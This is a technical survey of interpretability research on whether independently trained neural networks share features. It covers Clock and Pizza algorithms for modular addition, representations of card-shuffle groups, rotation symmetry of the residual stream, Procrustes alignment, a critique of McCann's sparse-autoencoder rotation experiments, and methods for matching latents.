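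On a twelve-hour clock, 8 + 6 and 12 + 2 both come to 2. The midpoint of 8 and 6 lies towards 7 o'clock, and the midpoint of 12 and 2 lies in the opposite direction, towards 1 o'clock, so both are on the same line through the centre. Every pair that sums to 2 has its midpoint on this line, so the network only has to determine which line the midpoint is on. The method fails for 4 and 10, which also sum to 2, because they are directly opposite each other and their midpoint is the centre of the clock, which lies on every line.

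This weakness shows up in the output scores. The two algorithms score a candidate $c$ as

$$Q_{\text{Clock}}=\cos(w(a+b-c)), \qquad Q_{\text{Pizza}}=\left|\cos\!\left(\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\right)\right|\cos(w(a+b-c)).$$

The extra factor is zero when the two numbers are opposite each other on the circle. The Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the output scores from single isolated circles in the constant-attention network, and the Clock formula explained about 75%.

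They also measured how much the score for the correct answer depends on the distance between the two numbers. Their index, which runs from 0 (distance accounts for all the variation) to 1 (it accounts for none), was 0.17 for the constant-attention network and 0.85 for the standard one. A second measure compared how the output responds to small changes in each of the two embeddings. The responses had an average cosine similarity of 0.99 in the constant-attention network and 0.33 in the standard one.

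Many of the networks in this study fit neither description. Among one-layer transformers that reached full accuracy, only about a third had embeddings that met the paper's strict criterion for circles. For transformers with two to four layers, the share was 6% to 12%. Others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, which the paper leaves largely unexplained. The catalogue of possible features is therefore complete only for networks that use circles, so a researcher should check that a network does before relying on the catalogue.

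Later work challenges the distinction between Clock and Pizza. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) re-examined one network of each kind from the original study. They grouped the MLP neurons by frequency and looked at the signals each group received before ReLU. In both networks, two dimensions captured over 99% of the variance, and the signals formed a filled disc. The Pizza algorithm should produce a disc, because the midpoints fill the inside of the circle, whereas the Clock algorithm should produce only the rim.

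Their explanation starts from the form of the neurons. In the first layer, a neuron's input is approximately $\cos(wa+\varphi_1)+\cos(wb+\varphi_2)$. If the two phases are equal, this becomes

$$(\cos wa+\cos wb)\cos\varphi-(\sin wa+\sin wb)\sin\varphi.$$

The quantities in brackets are twice the midpoint's coordinates. Each neuron therefore measures the midpoint's position along one direction in the plane, and only this direction varies between neurons. If the two phases were independent, the group would need four dimensions, and the signals would form a torus instead of a disc.

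Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues then trained hundreds of networks and recorded which pair of numbers activated each neuron most. In transformers with either kind of attention, these were nearly always pairs of equal or nearby numbers, which indicates equal phases. The distributions of these pairs differed between the two kinds of transformer, but they were closer to each other than to the distribution for an MLP that received the sum of the two embeddings. An MLP that received the embeddings side by side formed the torus. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the Clock algorithm is possible in theory but does not arise in practice.

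The algebra supports a link between the two algorithms. The three terms left after averaging over phases in the squared network can be rewritten as

$$\cos^2\!\left(\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\right)\cos(w(a+b-c)).$$

This is the Pizza score with its extra factor squared. So a layer of neurons with equal phases produces the dependence on distance, even though nobody designed the network to compute midpoints.

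Still, the disc describes only one stage of the computation. Sharing a disc before ReLU does not explain why the two original networks had very different scores for distance dependence and for their response to small changes. The two kinds of transformer probably have more in common than their names suggest, but the evidence does not show that they work identically from input to output.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm*, which shares several authors with the previous work, looks for what the networks have in common at a more abstract level. It observes that each neuron is active for a group of numbers that lie close together on the circle of its frequency. One such group leaves many possible answers, but groups from several frequencies overlap at the correct one. The paper likens this overlap to the Chinese Remainder Theorem. The description fits Clock, Pizza and MLPs without attention,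 and it is testable because it leads to the prediction about the number of frequencies. But because it fits all these networks, it cannot detect the differences between them, which limits its use for comparing twins.

### Beyond addition: combining shuffles

Modular addition belongs to a larger class of tasks in which waves are only one kind of feature. In mathematics, a group is a set of operations that can be combined and undone, such as the 120 ways to shuffle five cards. Two shuffles in a row are equivalent to a single shuffle, and a network can learn to predict which one. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, trained small networks on such tasks and proposed one algorithm for all of them.

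The algorithm uses a representation $\rho$, which assigns each operation a matrix so that multiplying two matrices corresponds to combining the operations. The network looks up the matrices for $a$ and $b$, multiplies them, and gives each candidate $c$ a score equal to the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of $\rho(a)\rho(b)\rho(c)^{-1}$. This product is the identity matrix when $c$ is correct, and the identity has the largest possible trace. For modular addition, the matrices are 2 × 2 rotations and the trace is $2\cos(w(a+b-c))$, so the algorithm reduces to the one Nanda and colleagues found.

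Every group has a fixed list of basic representations, which play the role of frequencies. Apart from a trivial one that treats all shuffles alike, the simplest one for shuffles is the sign, which is +1 if the shuffle takes an even number of swaps and −1 if odd. The sign can rule out only half of the possible answers, so a network needs another representation as well. The network that Chughtai and colleagues studied in detail used the sign and the standard representation, which is made of 4 × 4 matrices. Its embeddings occupied 17 of a possible 120 dimensions, with 1 for the sign and 16 for the entries of the standard matrices. The natural unit of comparison here is the 16-dimensional space, as the plane is in modular addition. Matching by correlation has the same problem as in modular addition, because entries from different basic representations are uncorrelated over the whole group.

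Chughtai and colleagues trained 50 networks on five-card shuffles, changing only the seed. Most learned two representations, usually the sign and standard representations, but some learned more, and the selection varied. Three other representations appeared less often, and one with 6 × 6 matrices never appeared. Chance therefore affects what these networks learn too, but some representations are more likely than others. The symmetry that makes all frequencies equally likely in modular addition does not apply here, because renaming the shuffles cannot turn a 1 × 1 matrix into a 4 × 4 matrix. Two of these networks are much more likely to share a feature than two networks that add modulo 113.

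They repeated the analysis on seven groups, with four seeds each, for both MLPs and transformers. The same algorithm appeared to fit every network, but the representations varied from seed to seed. They describe this as evidence for weak universality and against strong universality.

The case for the shared algorithm is weaker for shuffles than for modular addition. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm* cites later work by another team, which analysed networks trained on shuffles under the same conditions and found a different mechanism. Neurons in that mechanism respond to sets of related shuffles, such as all those that move the first card to third place. Because the two accounts attribute different orderly algorithms to the networks, signs of matrices in the weights may not be enough to identify the computation, even when they explain most of the variance.

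Variance can be a poor guide, as a measurement by Chughtai and colleagues shows. In the neurons devoted to the standard representation, the separate terms for $a$ and $b$ accounted for about 77% of the variance, and the term for their combination for only 11%. Removing the separate terms did not change the loss, but removing the combined term raised it from about 0.000002 to 7.55, which is worse than guessing. A comparison weighted by variance would mostly measure activity that has no effect on the answer. For the discs in modular addition, the remaining 1% of the variance could also matter.

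### Which kinds of sameness the evidence supports

The clearest evidence that twins share an algorithm comes from the five networks that Nanda and colleagues studied, because only the seed changed and removing the proposed features destroyed performance in every network. This shows that the networks all add waves, but not that their layers multiply those waves identically. The dispute over Clock and Pizza concerns the details of that multiplication, and the two networks at its centre were not twins because their attention differed.

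Whether two networks trained on the same task share features depends on their design and on the task. Small transformers trained to add modulo 113 mostly don't share features, wide networks without a trained embedding can have every frequency in common, and networks trained on shuffles fall in between. A low matching score on a new task therefore has at least two explanations, since the networks may use different algorithms or different features from the same family. Modular addition is unusual because a researcher can distinguish these explanations by sorting the features by frequency before comparing them.

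None of these comparisons shows that twins use the same directions. The original run and seed 4 both have a plane for frequency 42, but the task doesn't determine where that plane lies in a 128-dimensional residual stream.

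## Bringing both networks into one coordinate system

To compare the directions of two features, such as the planes that two addition networks use for frequency 42, a researcher has to know which direction in one residual stream corresponds to which direction in the other. Training both networks on the same task does not determine this correspondence, because a transformer computes the same function after any rotation of its residual stream, as long as its weights are rotated to match.

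### Why the axes are arbitrary

Suppose an MLP layer reads the stream $h$ through a matrix $W_{\text{in}}$, applies a nonlinear function $\sigma$ such as ReLU, and writes the result back through $W_{\text{out}}$. Let $Q$ be an orthogonal matrix, meaning one that rotates or reflects vectors without changing their lengths, so that $Q^\top Q = I$. Now replace $W_{\text{in}}$ by $W_{\text{in}}Q^\top$ and $W_{\text{out}}$ by $QW_{\text{out}}$. Given the rotated stream $Qh$, the new layer computes

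$$Qh + QW_{\text{out}}\,\sigma(W_{\text{in}}Q^\top Qh) = Q\big(h + W_{\text{out}}\,\sigma(W_{\text{in}}h)\big).$$

The rotation cancels before ReLU, so every neuron is as active as before, and the output is the old one rotated by $Q$. For example, a neuron with input weights (1, 0) receives 3 from the stream (3, 4). Rotating both by a quarter turn gives weights (0, 1) and stream (−4, 3), and the neuron still receives 3. If all the other weights that read or write the stream change in the same way, the network makes the same predictions.

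Normalisation complicates the rotation. Many transformers use RMSNorm, which divides the stream by the root mean square of its coordinates before each layer. Rotation does not affect that number, which depends only on the vector's length. But RMSNorm usually also multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain, and rotating a vector first can change the length of the result. For example, gains of 2 and 1 turn (3, 4) into (6, 4). Rotating (3, 4) by 90 degrees gives (−4, 3), which the same gains turn into (−8, 3), a longer vector. Folding the gains into the next layer's weights solves this and leaves RMSNorm without gains.

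LayerNorm, an older alternative, also subtracts the mean of the coordinates. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that this singles out the direction in which all coordinates are equal. For example, (3, 4) and (−4, 3) have the same length, but subtracting the mean turns them into (−0.5, 0.5) and (−3.5, 3.5), and the second result is seven times as long as the first. *SliceGPT* (2024), a method for compressing language models, avoids this by building the subtraction into the weights that write to the stream, so that only an RMSNorm remains.

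For ordinary transformers, the symmetry covers only rotations and reflections. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) describes it more broadly, as holding for any invertible linear map, but that is true only without normalisation. *DOTResize* (2025) notes that a general invertible map does not pass through RMSNorm unchanged, because stretching an axis changes the length of the vector. Rotations and reflections still leave 64 × 63/2 = 2,016 free parameters for a stream of 64 dimensions, and 130,816 for one of 512.

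The rotation has to be the same at every layer, since each layer adds its output to the stream it received. *SliceGPT* uses different rotations for different layers, but only by inserting into the residual connection an extra matrix that an ordinary transformer lacks.

Attention heads and neurons have symmetries of their own. Reordering the heads doesn't change what the network computes, and rotating a head's queries and keys together leaves their inner products unchanged. *Privacy from Symmetry* (2026) proves that a rotation of the residual stream can be combined with rotations inside attention and a reordering of the MLP neurons without changing a transformer block's function. The neurons can be reordered but not rotated, because rotating before ReLU can give a different result from rotating after it. For example, ReLU turns (1, −1) into (1, 0), which a quarter turn takes to (0, 1), but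 applying the quarter turn first gives (1, 1), which ReLU leaves unchanged. These extra symmetries matter when comparing weights, heads or neurons, but they don't affect the residual stream.

### Axes that the optimiser favours

If features point in random directions, the coordinates of an activation should look like draws from a Gaussian distribution. Elhage and colleagues tested this on a language model with 200 million parameters and found the prediction badly wrong. In a typical layer, 20 to 60 of the 1,280 coordinates sometimes took values beyond ±6, far in the tails.

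They measured the effect by kurtosis, the mean fourth power of the deviations from the mean, divided by the squared variance. A Gaussian has a kurtosis of 3. A vector with 99 entries of 1 or −1, in nearly equal numbers, and one entry of 20 has a kurtosis of about 63. The kurtosis of the model's activations was far from 3, but after a random rotation it was almost exactly 3, so the large values belonged to particular axes.

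Outliers were just as large in a model with a rotation-neutral RMSNorm, which counts against LayerNorm as their cause. To test whether rounding errors were the cause, Elhage and colleagues rotated the weights of the finished model, and its loss changed by much less than it varies between seeds. They also trained a model with a fixed random rotation between the residual stream and the layers. It performed as well as the original, and its stream had a kurtosis of about 3, but the outliers reappeared in the coordinates the layers computed in.

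That left the optimiser as the most likely cause. Adam, the usual choice for transformers, divides each weight's update by the recent size of that weight's gradient. For a gradient of (3, 4), its first step is roughly (1, 1). If we rotate the axes so that the same gradient becomes (5, 0), the step is roughly (1, 0), which is (0.6, 0.8) in the old coordinates, a different direction from (1, 1). Plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) moves in proportion to the gradient, so its step is the same however we rotate the axes.

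Elhage and colleagues did not test Adam directly, but Caples and Neuhaus did in *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*. They trained a model with 12 million parameters on children's stories, once with Adam and once with SGD with momentum. Excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) rose above 100 with Adam and stayed near 0 with SGD. SGD needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss. This is good evidence that Adam causes the privileged basis, at least in a small model.

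Networks with favoured axes still need to be aligned. Adam applies the same rule to every coordinate, so which ones become outliers depends on chance and may differ between the two networks. Outliers can also distort the alignment. A coordinate 20 times as large as the others counts 400 times as much in a squared error, so it helps to fit the rotation both with and without the largest coordinates.

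### Fitting the rotation

The orthogonal Procrustes problem is to find the rotation or reflection that brings one set of points as close as possible to another. The researcher runs networks A and B on the same inputs and records their activations at the same layer. After subtracting each network's mean, she stacks the activations as the rows of two matrices, $A$ and $B$, so that row 1 in both comes from the same token. The aim is to choose the orthogonal matrix $R$ that minimises

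$$\lVert BR - A\rVert^2 = \lVert B\rVert^2 + \lVert A\rVert^2 - 2\,\mathrm{tr}(R^\top B^\top A),$$

where the trace, tr, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Only the last term depends on $R$, so the best $R$ makes that trace as large as possible. A singular value decomposition writes $B^\top A$ as $U\Sigma V^\top$, where $U$ and $V$ are orthogonal and $\Sigma$ is diagonal with no negative entries. The trace is then the sum of the entries of $\Sigma$, each multiplied by a diagonal entry of the orthogonal matrix $V^\top R^\top U$. No entry of an orthogonal matrix exceeds 1, so the best choice makes this matrix the identity, which gives

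$$R = UV^\top.$$

Suppose that four inputs produce these activations:

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\-2&0\\0&1\\0&-1\end{pmatrix},\qquad B=\begin{pmatrix}0&2\\0&-2\\-1&0\\1&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad B^\top A=\begin{pmatrix}0&-2\\8&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

The singular values are 8 and 2, and

$$R=UV^\top=\begin{pmatrix}0&-1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

Multiplying B's first activation, (0, 2), by $R$ gives (2, 0), which is A's first activation. The other three also match exactly, so $R$ explains all the variance.

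Now suppose B represents its second feature twice as strongly, so its last two rows are (−2, 0) and (2, 0). The best $R$ stays the same, but it now maps those rows to (0, 2) and (0, −2) instead of (0, 1) and (0, −1). The squared error is 2, and the squared entries of $A$ sum to 10, so the rotation explains 80% of the variance.

A researcher should score $R$ on inputs she did not use to fit it. The data determine $R$ only in directions where both networks' activations vary together. If every activation lay along the first axis, for example, a matrix that reflects the second axis would fit as well as one that doesn't. In a 512-dimensional stream with activity in only 100 dimensions, most of $R$ is arbitrary.

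### Stitching and whole-space scores

An affine map multiplies by any matrix and adds a constant, so it can stretch and shear as well as rotate. In the last example, halving the second coordinate after the rotation would raise the explained variance from 80% to 100%. Researchers use such maps for stitching, in which the early layers of one network feed the later layers of another through a fitted map. If the combined network still predicts well, the map has preserved the information the later layers use. McCann cites Chen and colleagues (2025), who fitted affine maps between language models of different sizes. They used the maps to transfer SAE weights to the larger model, which reduced the compute needed to train its dictionary.

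An affine map's flexibility is a drawback when comparing networks trained on the same task. If a feature is only 1% as strong in network B as in network A, an affine map can multiply it by 100 and hide the difference, which a rotation can't do. An affine map in 512 dimensions also has 262,656 free parameters, so it can perfectly match almost any 513 pairs of activations, even unrelated ones. It is probably best to report both the affine and rotation fits on held-out inputs, because the gap between them measures how much stretching is needed to match the two networks.

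Another approach avoids fitting a map and gives one similarity score for the two spaces. Linear centred kernel alignment (CKA) is

$$\mathrm{CKA}(A,B)=\frac{\lVert B^\top A\rVert^2}{\lVert A^\top A\rVert\,\lVert B^\top B\rVert},$$

where the norm is the square root of the sum of squared entries. It is 1 for the rotated pair above and about 0.86 when B's second feature is twice as strong. If B represents its first feature twice as strongly instead, the score is about 0.98, but neither number identifies the feature that differs. CKA can also miss a difference altogether. If A has two uncorrelated features with variances of 100 and 1, and B has only the first, their CKA is 0.99995.

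Lan and colleagues use two other scores of this kind. Singular value canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA) reduces each space to its main directions, finds the combinations that correlate best across the two spaces, and averages their correlations. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) lists the distances between all pairs of points in each space and correlates the two lists. Researchers usually apply these scores to activations, where the points are inputs. Lan and colleagues apply them to decoder directions, where the points are latents, and compare the score with that of randomly paired latents. In both cases, each score is a single number for the whole space, which is useful for screening many pairs of layers, but finding which features differ requires a map between the spaces.

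### McCann's rotation experiments

McCann (2026) proposes that twins compute the same function in residual streams that differ by a uniformly random rotation, and that one Procrustes fit is enough to transfer a dictionary from one twin to the other.

McCann's bracket-matching transformers have 104,448 parameters. Each has two layers, a 64-dimensional residual stream, four heads per layer and RMSNorm with the gains folded in. At every position, the network outputs the current symbol, the number of open brackets (up to 8) and whether the string is still valid. McCann compared networks within two groups, five with shared frozen input and output weights and five independent ones. He then repeated the analysis on the nine public Pythia-70m seeds, which have 512-dimensional streams and share no weights.

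He trained an SAE on the residual stream of a reference network, usually with eight latents per dimension, and applied it to the same inputs in a twin. The SAE failed on the twin. In the frozen group, EV was negative at every site after the input, and with a larger dictionary the average EV was as low as −6.56 at one site. He then fitted $R$ at each site and applied the same SAE to the rotated activations. This brought EV within 0.025 of the SAE's EV on the reference network.

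McCann also ran the reference network's SAE on both sets of activations and correlated each latent's activity between them, because EV does not measure whether a latent is active on the same tokens in both networks. Comparing a network with itself gave correlations of 0.96 to 1.00.

| | Frozen weights, brackets | Independent, brackets | Pythia-70m |
|---|---|---|---|
| EV before rotation | Negative at all internal sites | −1.53 to −0.58 | −2.11 to 0.75 |
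| EV after rotation | 0.976 to 0.990 | 0.965 to 0.987 | 0.85 to 0.99 |
| Activity correlation before rotation | 0.03 to 0.51 | Not given | 0.009 to 0.075 |
| Activity correlation after rotation | 0.27 to 0.74 | Not given | 0.252 to 0.437 |
| Distance of $R$ from the identity | 9.4 to 10.7 | 10.80 to 11.25 | 31.99 on average |
| Distance expected for a random rotation | 11.31 | 11.31 | 32.00 |

McCann also compared two checkpoints of a single Pythia run, at steps 3,000 and 143,000, using the fourth of its six layers. The dictionary had an EV of 0.907 on its own checkpoint, −0.86 on the other before rotation, and 0.73 after it. The distance of $R$ from the identity was 16.81, so the average cosine between a direction and its rotated image was about 0.72. The stream therefore seems to rotate during training too, though by less than it differs between seeds. McCann considers this his least secure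 result because it comes from one layer of one pair of checkpoints.

### Do the rotated twins share features?

The failure before rotation and the recovery after it are clear results, but they support less than McCann concludes. The objections below rest on his figures and on short calculations, not on a published reply or a repeat of the experiments.

One of McCann's results contradicts the rest. He trained a separate SAE on each network and compared the decoder directions without rotating them. The best match for a latent had an average cosine of 0.91 to 0.93 on Pythia and 0.89 in the frozen bracket networks. If the two streams differed by a random rotation, the directions of corresponding features would differ by that rotation too, and the best match would be no better than chance, which is about 0.16 for 4,096 random directions in 512 dimensions.

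McCann says that the SAEs' decoders line up while their encoders, which read activations, do not. But an SAE's decoder has to rebuild the activations its encoder reads, so both work in the same network's coordinates. If B's activations are a rotated copy of A's, B's decoder directions should be rotated too.

More likely, all the SAEs started from the same random weights and their decoder directions barely moved. Korznikov and colleagues showed that an SAE can reconstruct activations well with decoder directions held close to their random starting points. McCann does not say whether his SAEs shared their starting weights, and his released code would be the place to check. He used only 65,536 tokens to train and evaluate the Pythia dictionaries, so training had little data with which to move the directions.

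Comparisons of dictionaries trained from different starting weights make the high cosines look even less like a sign of shared features. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that only 30% of latents recurred when they retrained a large SAE on the same network with a new seed. Liu, in *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, reports that decoder agreement between seeds is still at the chance level derived in the paper when reconstruction error is already low. Agreement rises with much longer training, but it levelled off at an average best cosine of 0.73 in a small transformer trained on a task modulo 113. It would be odd if different networks agreed at 98% of latents, the share that passed McCann's cosine threshold of 0.5, when two dictionaries for one network agree so much less. Two simple checks would settle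 the matter: retraining the SAEs from different seeds, and comparing decoder directions after applying $R$.

McCann misdescribes at least two of the works he names when he presents the high cosines as the SAE literature's standard evidence for universality, which his rotation test then undermines. Bricken and colleagues matched latents by activity. Lan and colleagues did the same and then used scores that rotation does not change, so neither result depends on two networks sharing axes.

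The EV after rotation is also weak evidence of shared features. McCann fed the SAE random Gaussian vectors with the same mean and covariance as the real activations. These vectors contain no brackets, depths or other features, yet their EV was 0.94 to 0.98, compared with 0.976 to 0.990 for the rotated twins in the frozen group. Most of the recovery could therefore come from aligning the directions of high variance.

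A more basic problem with using EV here is that it measures how well the SAE reconstructs B's rotated activations, without comparing them with A's activations on the same inputs. Once $R$ is fixed, shuffling B's inputs does not change the EV, so the pairing of inputs matters only while fitting $R$. The explained variance of the fit itself, as in the two-dimensional example, would be more informative, but McCann does not report it.

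It is also unclear how much of the original failure was due to rotation. McCann subtracted the means when fitting $R$, but he does not report how the SAE performs when only the means are aligned. A large difference between the two networks' mean activations could make the EV negative by itself.

Overfitting is a smaller worry. McCann seems to have fitted and scored $R$ on the same batch, and he mentions no held-out inputs. But $R$ has only 2,016 free parameters, and for the bracket networks the batch had 1,024 sequences, which give thousands of activations of 64 numbers each. A held-out score would probably be a little lower, and it would take very little compute to check.

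The activity correlations are the study's best evidence because they depend on pairing the inputs. On Pythia, the average rose from almost zero to between 0.25 and 0.44, and the share of latents with a correlation above 0.5 rose from at most 8% to between 15% and 51%, depending on the site. Many latents therefore respond to related inputs in both networks, but the correlations are still far below those of a network with itself. McCann attributes the shortfall to a small part of the relationship that a rotation cannot capture. This is possible, and an affine fit would test it, but the twins may also have some different features.

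### Is the rotation random?

McCann offers two pieces of evidence that $R$ is a uniformly random rotation. Its distance from the identity matches the random expectation, $\sqrt{2d}$, and its eigenvalues spread evenly round a circle. Neither is a demanding test. For any orthogonal matrix in $d$ dimensions,

$$\lVert R-I\rVert^2 = 2d-2\,\mathrm{tr}(R),$$

so a distance near $\sqrt{2d}$ means only that the trace is near zero. A matrix that moves every coordinate one place along, and the last to the front, has a trace of exactly zero. In 512 dimensions its distance from the identity is exactly 32, and its eigenvalues are perfectly evenly spaced, although there is nothing random about it. The eigenvalues of a randomly chosen permutation are also close to evenly spread.

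McCann compared the eigenvalue angles with those of simulated random rotations, using a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. The gap was 0.0027 (p = 1.000), whereas independent samples of those sizes would typically differ by about 0.013. The p-value is near 1 because the eigenvalues of a single matrix are not independent. They tend to repel one another and so are more evenly spaced than independent draws. The shifting matrix would also pass this test. McCann ruled out permutations separately, by finding that the nearest one to $R$ was 29.6 away, about the distance expected by chance.

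In the bracket networks, the rotations are not uniformly random even by the distance measure. Their distance of 10.80, compared with 11.31 for a trace of zero, corresponds to a trace of 5.7. The trace of a random 64-dimensional rotation has an expected value of zero and a standard deviation of about 1, so 5.7 is more than five standard deviations away. One possible reason is that even the independent networks use the same fixed six-number code for position. If this code enters the same coordinates in each network, it would hold up to six directions in place and raise the trace by up to 6. McCann says that the shared input and output weights in the frozen group fix still more directions.

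$R$ can also look random when the network has hardly changed. McCann compared the activations of one bracket network at steps 30,000 and 58,000. The dictionary transferred with an EV of at least 0.90 without any rotation, yet $R$ at the input was 10.4 from the identity. The activations there vary in at most 14 of the 64 dimensions, because only nine kinds of token and six positional numbers contribute to them, so $R$ is arbitrary in the other 50.

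A random rotation $R$ would not be surprising. If every direction is equally likely at initialisation and the optimiser treats all directions alike, then each trained network is exactly as likely as any rotated version of it. $R$ would then be uniformly random whatever the networks had learned, even if they had trained on different tasks. Adam does not treat all directions quite alike, but a random-looking $R$ is still not evidence for or against shared features.

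The symmetry allows only one rotation for the whole network, but McCann fits a separate $R$ at each site. If twins were rotated copies of each other, the $R$ from one layer should also work at the next, at least in the directions with enough activity to determine it. This would be a more telling check, but he does not report trying it. His claim that the best map is "not merely affine but *orthogonal*" is also untested, because the Procrustes formula can only return an orthogonal matrix.

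### Weights and steering vectors

If twins were exact rotated copies, a researcher could also align their weights. McCann tried this in the frozen group. He searched over the order of heads and neurons, rotations inside each head, the scale of each neuron and the rotation of the stream, from 32 starting points per pair. This left the weight mismatch of about 0.5 mentioned earlier. An extra step that gradually adjusted the rotation reduced the mismatch to between 0.26 and 0.30, still far above the threshold of 0.001 he had set in advance.

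Some of the mismatch has no effect on behaviour. In the reference network, two heads in the second layer have large weights, but replacing their outputs with the mean hardly changes the loss. The task does not force such heads to converge. Rotating the stream also adds mismatch in this group, because it makes identical frozen weights differ.

Unused heads are only part of the explanation. McCann replaced the output of each of ten components with its mean and recorded the rise in loss. The increases in one twin correlated with those in the aligned reference network at only 0.52 to 0.69. This estimate is rough because it uses only ten points, and a poor alignment could have lowered it. Still, the twins seem to divide the computation differently among their components, which they would not do if they differed only by a rotation.

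McCann then looked for a rotation that would align weights and activations together, by minimising

$$(1-\lambda)\times\text{weight error}+\lambda\times\text{activation error}$$

for $\lambda$ = 0, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100. Every setting above zero gave a worse result on both errors than $\lambda$ = 0, and he concludes that the best rotations for weights and for activations lie in separate regions that no compromise connects. A fault in the search is a better explanation. At $\lambda$ = 1 only the activation error counts, and the Procrustes formula gives the best possible answer directly, so a search that does worse than the weights-only solution has failed. At 10 and 100 the formula as printed gives the weight error a negative factor, which rewards a mismatch. The failure of the weight alignment stands, but the reason for it is open.

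The steering experiments leave a similar gap. A steering vector is a direction added to the residual stream to change the output. McCann made each one by subtracting the mean activation on one kind of input from the mean on another, then added it to the twins without rotating it. Of the three vectors he tried in the frozen group, only the one for bracket depth worked unchanged. A vector that suppresses the "invalid" answer needed about four times the strength. The third, meant to amplify the signal for closing brackets, had no effect on the original at low strength but cut the twins' accuracy by 0.183.

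On Pythia, McCann tested vectors for sentiment, names and the size of numbers. They changed the twins' output probabilities 1.8 to 10 times as much as the original's, measured by KL divergence. McCann calls this "inverted" transfer, but KL divergence is never negative, so it cannot show that an effect has reversed. A random rotation would make the vector nearly perpendicular to the twin's own version of it, with a typical cosine of about 0.04, positive or negative. The larger effect may just be the damage done by an arbitrary vector of that length.

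McCann recommends rotating steering vectors by $R$ before using them in a twin. In his paper, he describes the prediction that this works as qualitatively confirmed, but the only evidence is that unrotated vectors fail. In *Features of SAEs are universal*, his own summary of the study, he lists the benefit of rotation among the predictions still to test. A fair test would add the rotated vector to the twin and compare its effect with those of the unrotated vector, a random vector of the same length, and the vector computed from the twin's own activations.

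## Matching features one by one

A rotation maps one network's whole residual stream onto the other's, but it does not identify which latents correspond. The latents in two separately trained dictionaries are in unrelated orders, so a researcher has to pair them, and some may have no counterpart. The match rate, which is the share of latents that have a partner, depends on how she scores the pairs, how she assigns partners and which inputs she uses.

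### The procedure

1. Train one SAE on each network at the same layer, with the same settings but different seeds.
2. Run both networks on the same inputs and record the activity of every latent at every token.
3. Correlate every latent in network A with every latent in network B. If $f_i(t)$ and $g_j(t)$ are the activities of two latents at token $t$, with means $\mu_i$ and $\nu_j$ and standard deviations $\sigma_i$ and $\tau_j$, then over $N$ tokens

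$$C_{ij}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\frac{(f_i(t)-\mu_i)(g_j(t)-\nu_j)}{\sigma_i\,\tau_j}.$$

4. Pair the latents, using the matrix $C$.
5. Set a threshold from a control, and count the pairs above it as matches.
6. Read the unmatched latents.

Two dictionaries of 4,096 latents give a matrix of about 17 million correlations, which can be computed batch by batch without storing the activations. Latents that never fire on the chosen inputs have no defined correlation, so it is best to count them separately. Step 4 picks the highest of thousands of noisy correlations, which makes the chosen pairs look better than they are. Measuring their correlations again on fresh inputs removes this bias.

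To interpret a latent with no match in the other network, a researcher first looks at the inputs that activate it most. The researcher can then check whether it fires often enough for a reliable correlation, and whether a weighted sum of several latents in the other network predicts its activity. If the sum predicts it well, the two dictionaries have split the same information into latents differently. If the latent fires often enough but the sum predicts it poorly, it may reflect a real difference between the networks.

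### Activity, direction and effect

Activation correlation is the usual score because it needs no alignment, but it mixes whether two latents fire on the same tokens with whether they fire equally strongly. Suppose two latents are active on the same four tokens out of 1,000, one with strengths 4, 3, 2 and 1 and the other with 1, 2, 3 and 4. Their correlation is only 0.67. Replacing every positive activation with 1 raises the correlation to 1, so it is worth computing both versions.

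The second possible score is the similarity between decoder directions. After fitting the Procrustes rotation $R$, the researcher multiplies each of B's decoder directions by $R$ and computes the cosine similarity between the result and each of A's. Once $R$ is known, this works even for latents that don't fire on the test inputs, which helps with rare features. But any error in $R$ lowers the scores. Decoder directions can also stay close to their random starting points, as Korznikov and colleagues found, which hides real matches if the dictionaries started from different seeds.

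Matching features by activity or by direction can give similar results when both measures are reliable. Lan and colleagues trained two dictionaries on a one-layer model of children's stories. Both dictionaries describe the same network, so their directions can be compared without a rotation. They paired latents by activity and, separately, by cosine, then used SVCCA to measure how well the paired directions lined up. The score was 0.94 for pairing by activity, after some filtering, and 0.92 for pairing by cosine.

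The third score compares the latents' effects on the output. Bricken and colleagues found low correlations of effect for some pairs with nearly identical activity, partly because small differences across many tokens can outweigh a large shared effect on one. Suppose two latents both raise one token's score by 5, and their effects on 50,000 other tokens are independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. The shared effect adds 25/50,000, or 0.0005, to the average product of their effects, while the variance of each latent's effects is about 0.0105. The correlation is therefore about 0.05, even though both latents have the same main effect.

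Weighting effects by the tokens that actually came next reduces this problem. Bricken and colleagues also considered a more direct measure, deleting each latent at every position and comparing the damage, but judged that it would take too much computation. It may be feasible in a small transformer with a few hundred latents. Activity is probably the best score for finding pairs, with direction and effect as checks.

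### Best match or one-to-one

The simplest method pairs each latent in A with the latent in B that has the highest correlation with it. Several latents in A can then be paired with the same latent in B. One-to-one pairing uses each latent at most once and maximizes the total correlation. The Hungarian algorithm finds this pairing in a number of steps that grows roughly as the cube of the number of latents.

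The two methods disagree on this matrix:

| | B1 | B2 | B3 | B4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| A2 | 0.85 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| A3 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.70 | 0.05 |
| A4 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.10 |

Best-match pairing matches A1 and A2 to B1, and A3 and A4 to B3. The average correlation is 0.76, and all four latents have a match at a threshold of 0.5. In the other direction, B1 and B2 are matched to A1, and B3 to A3, but B4's highest correlation with any A latent is 0.10. The average falls to 0.63, and only three of the four latents have a match.

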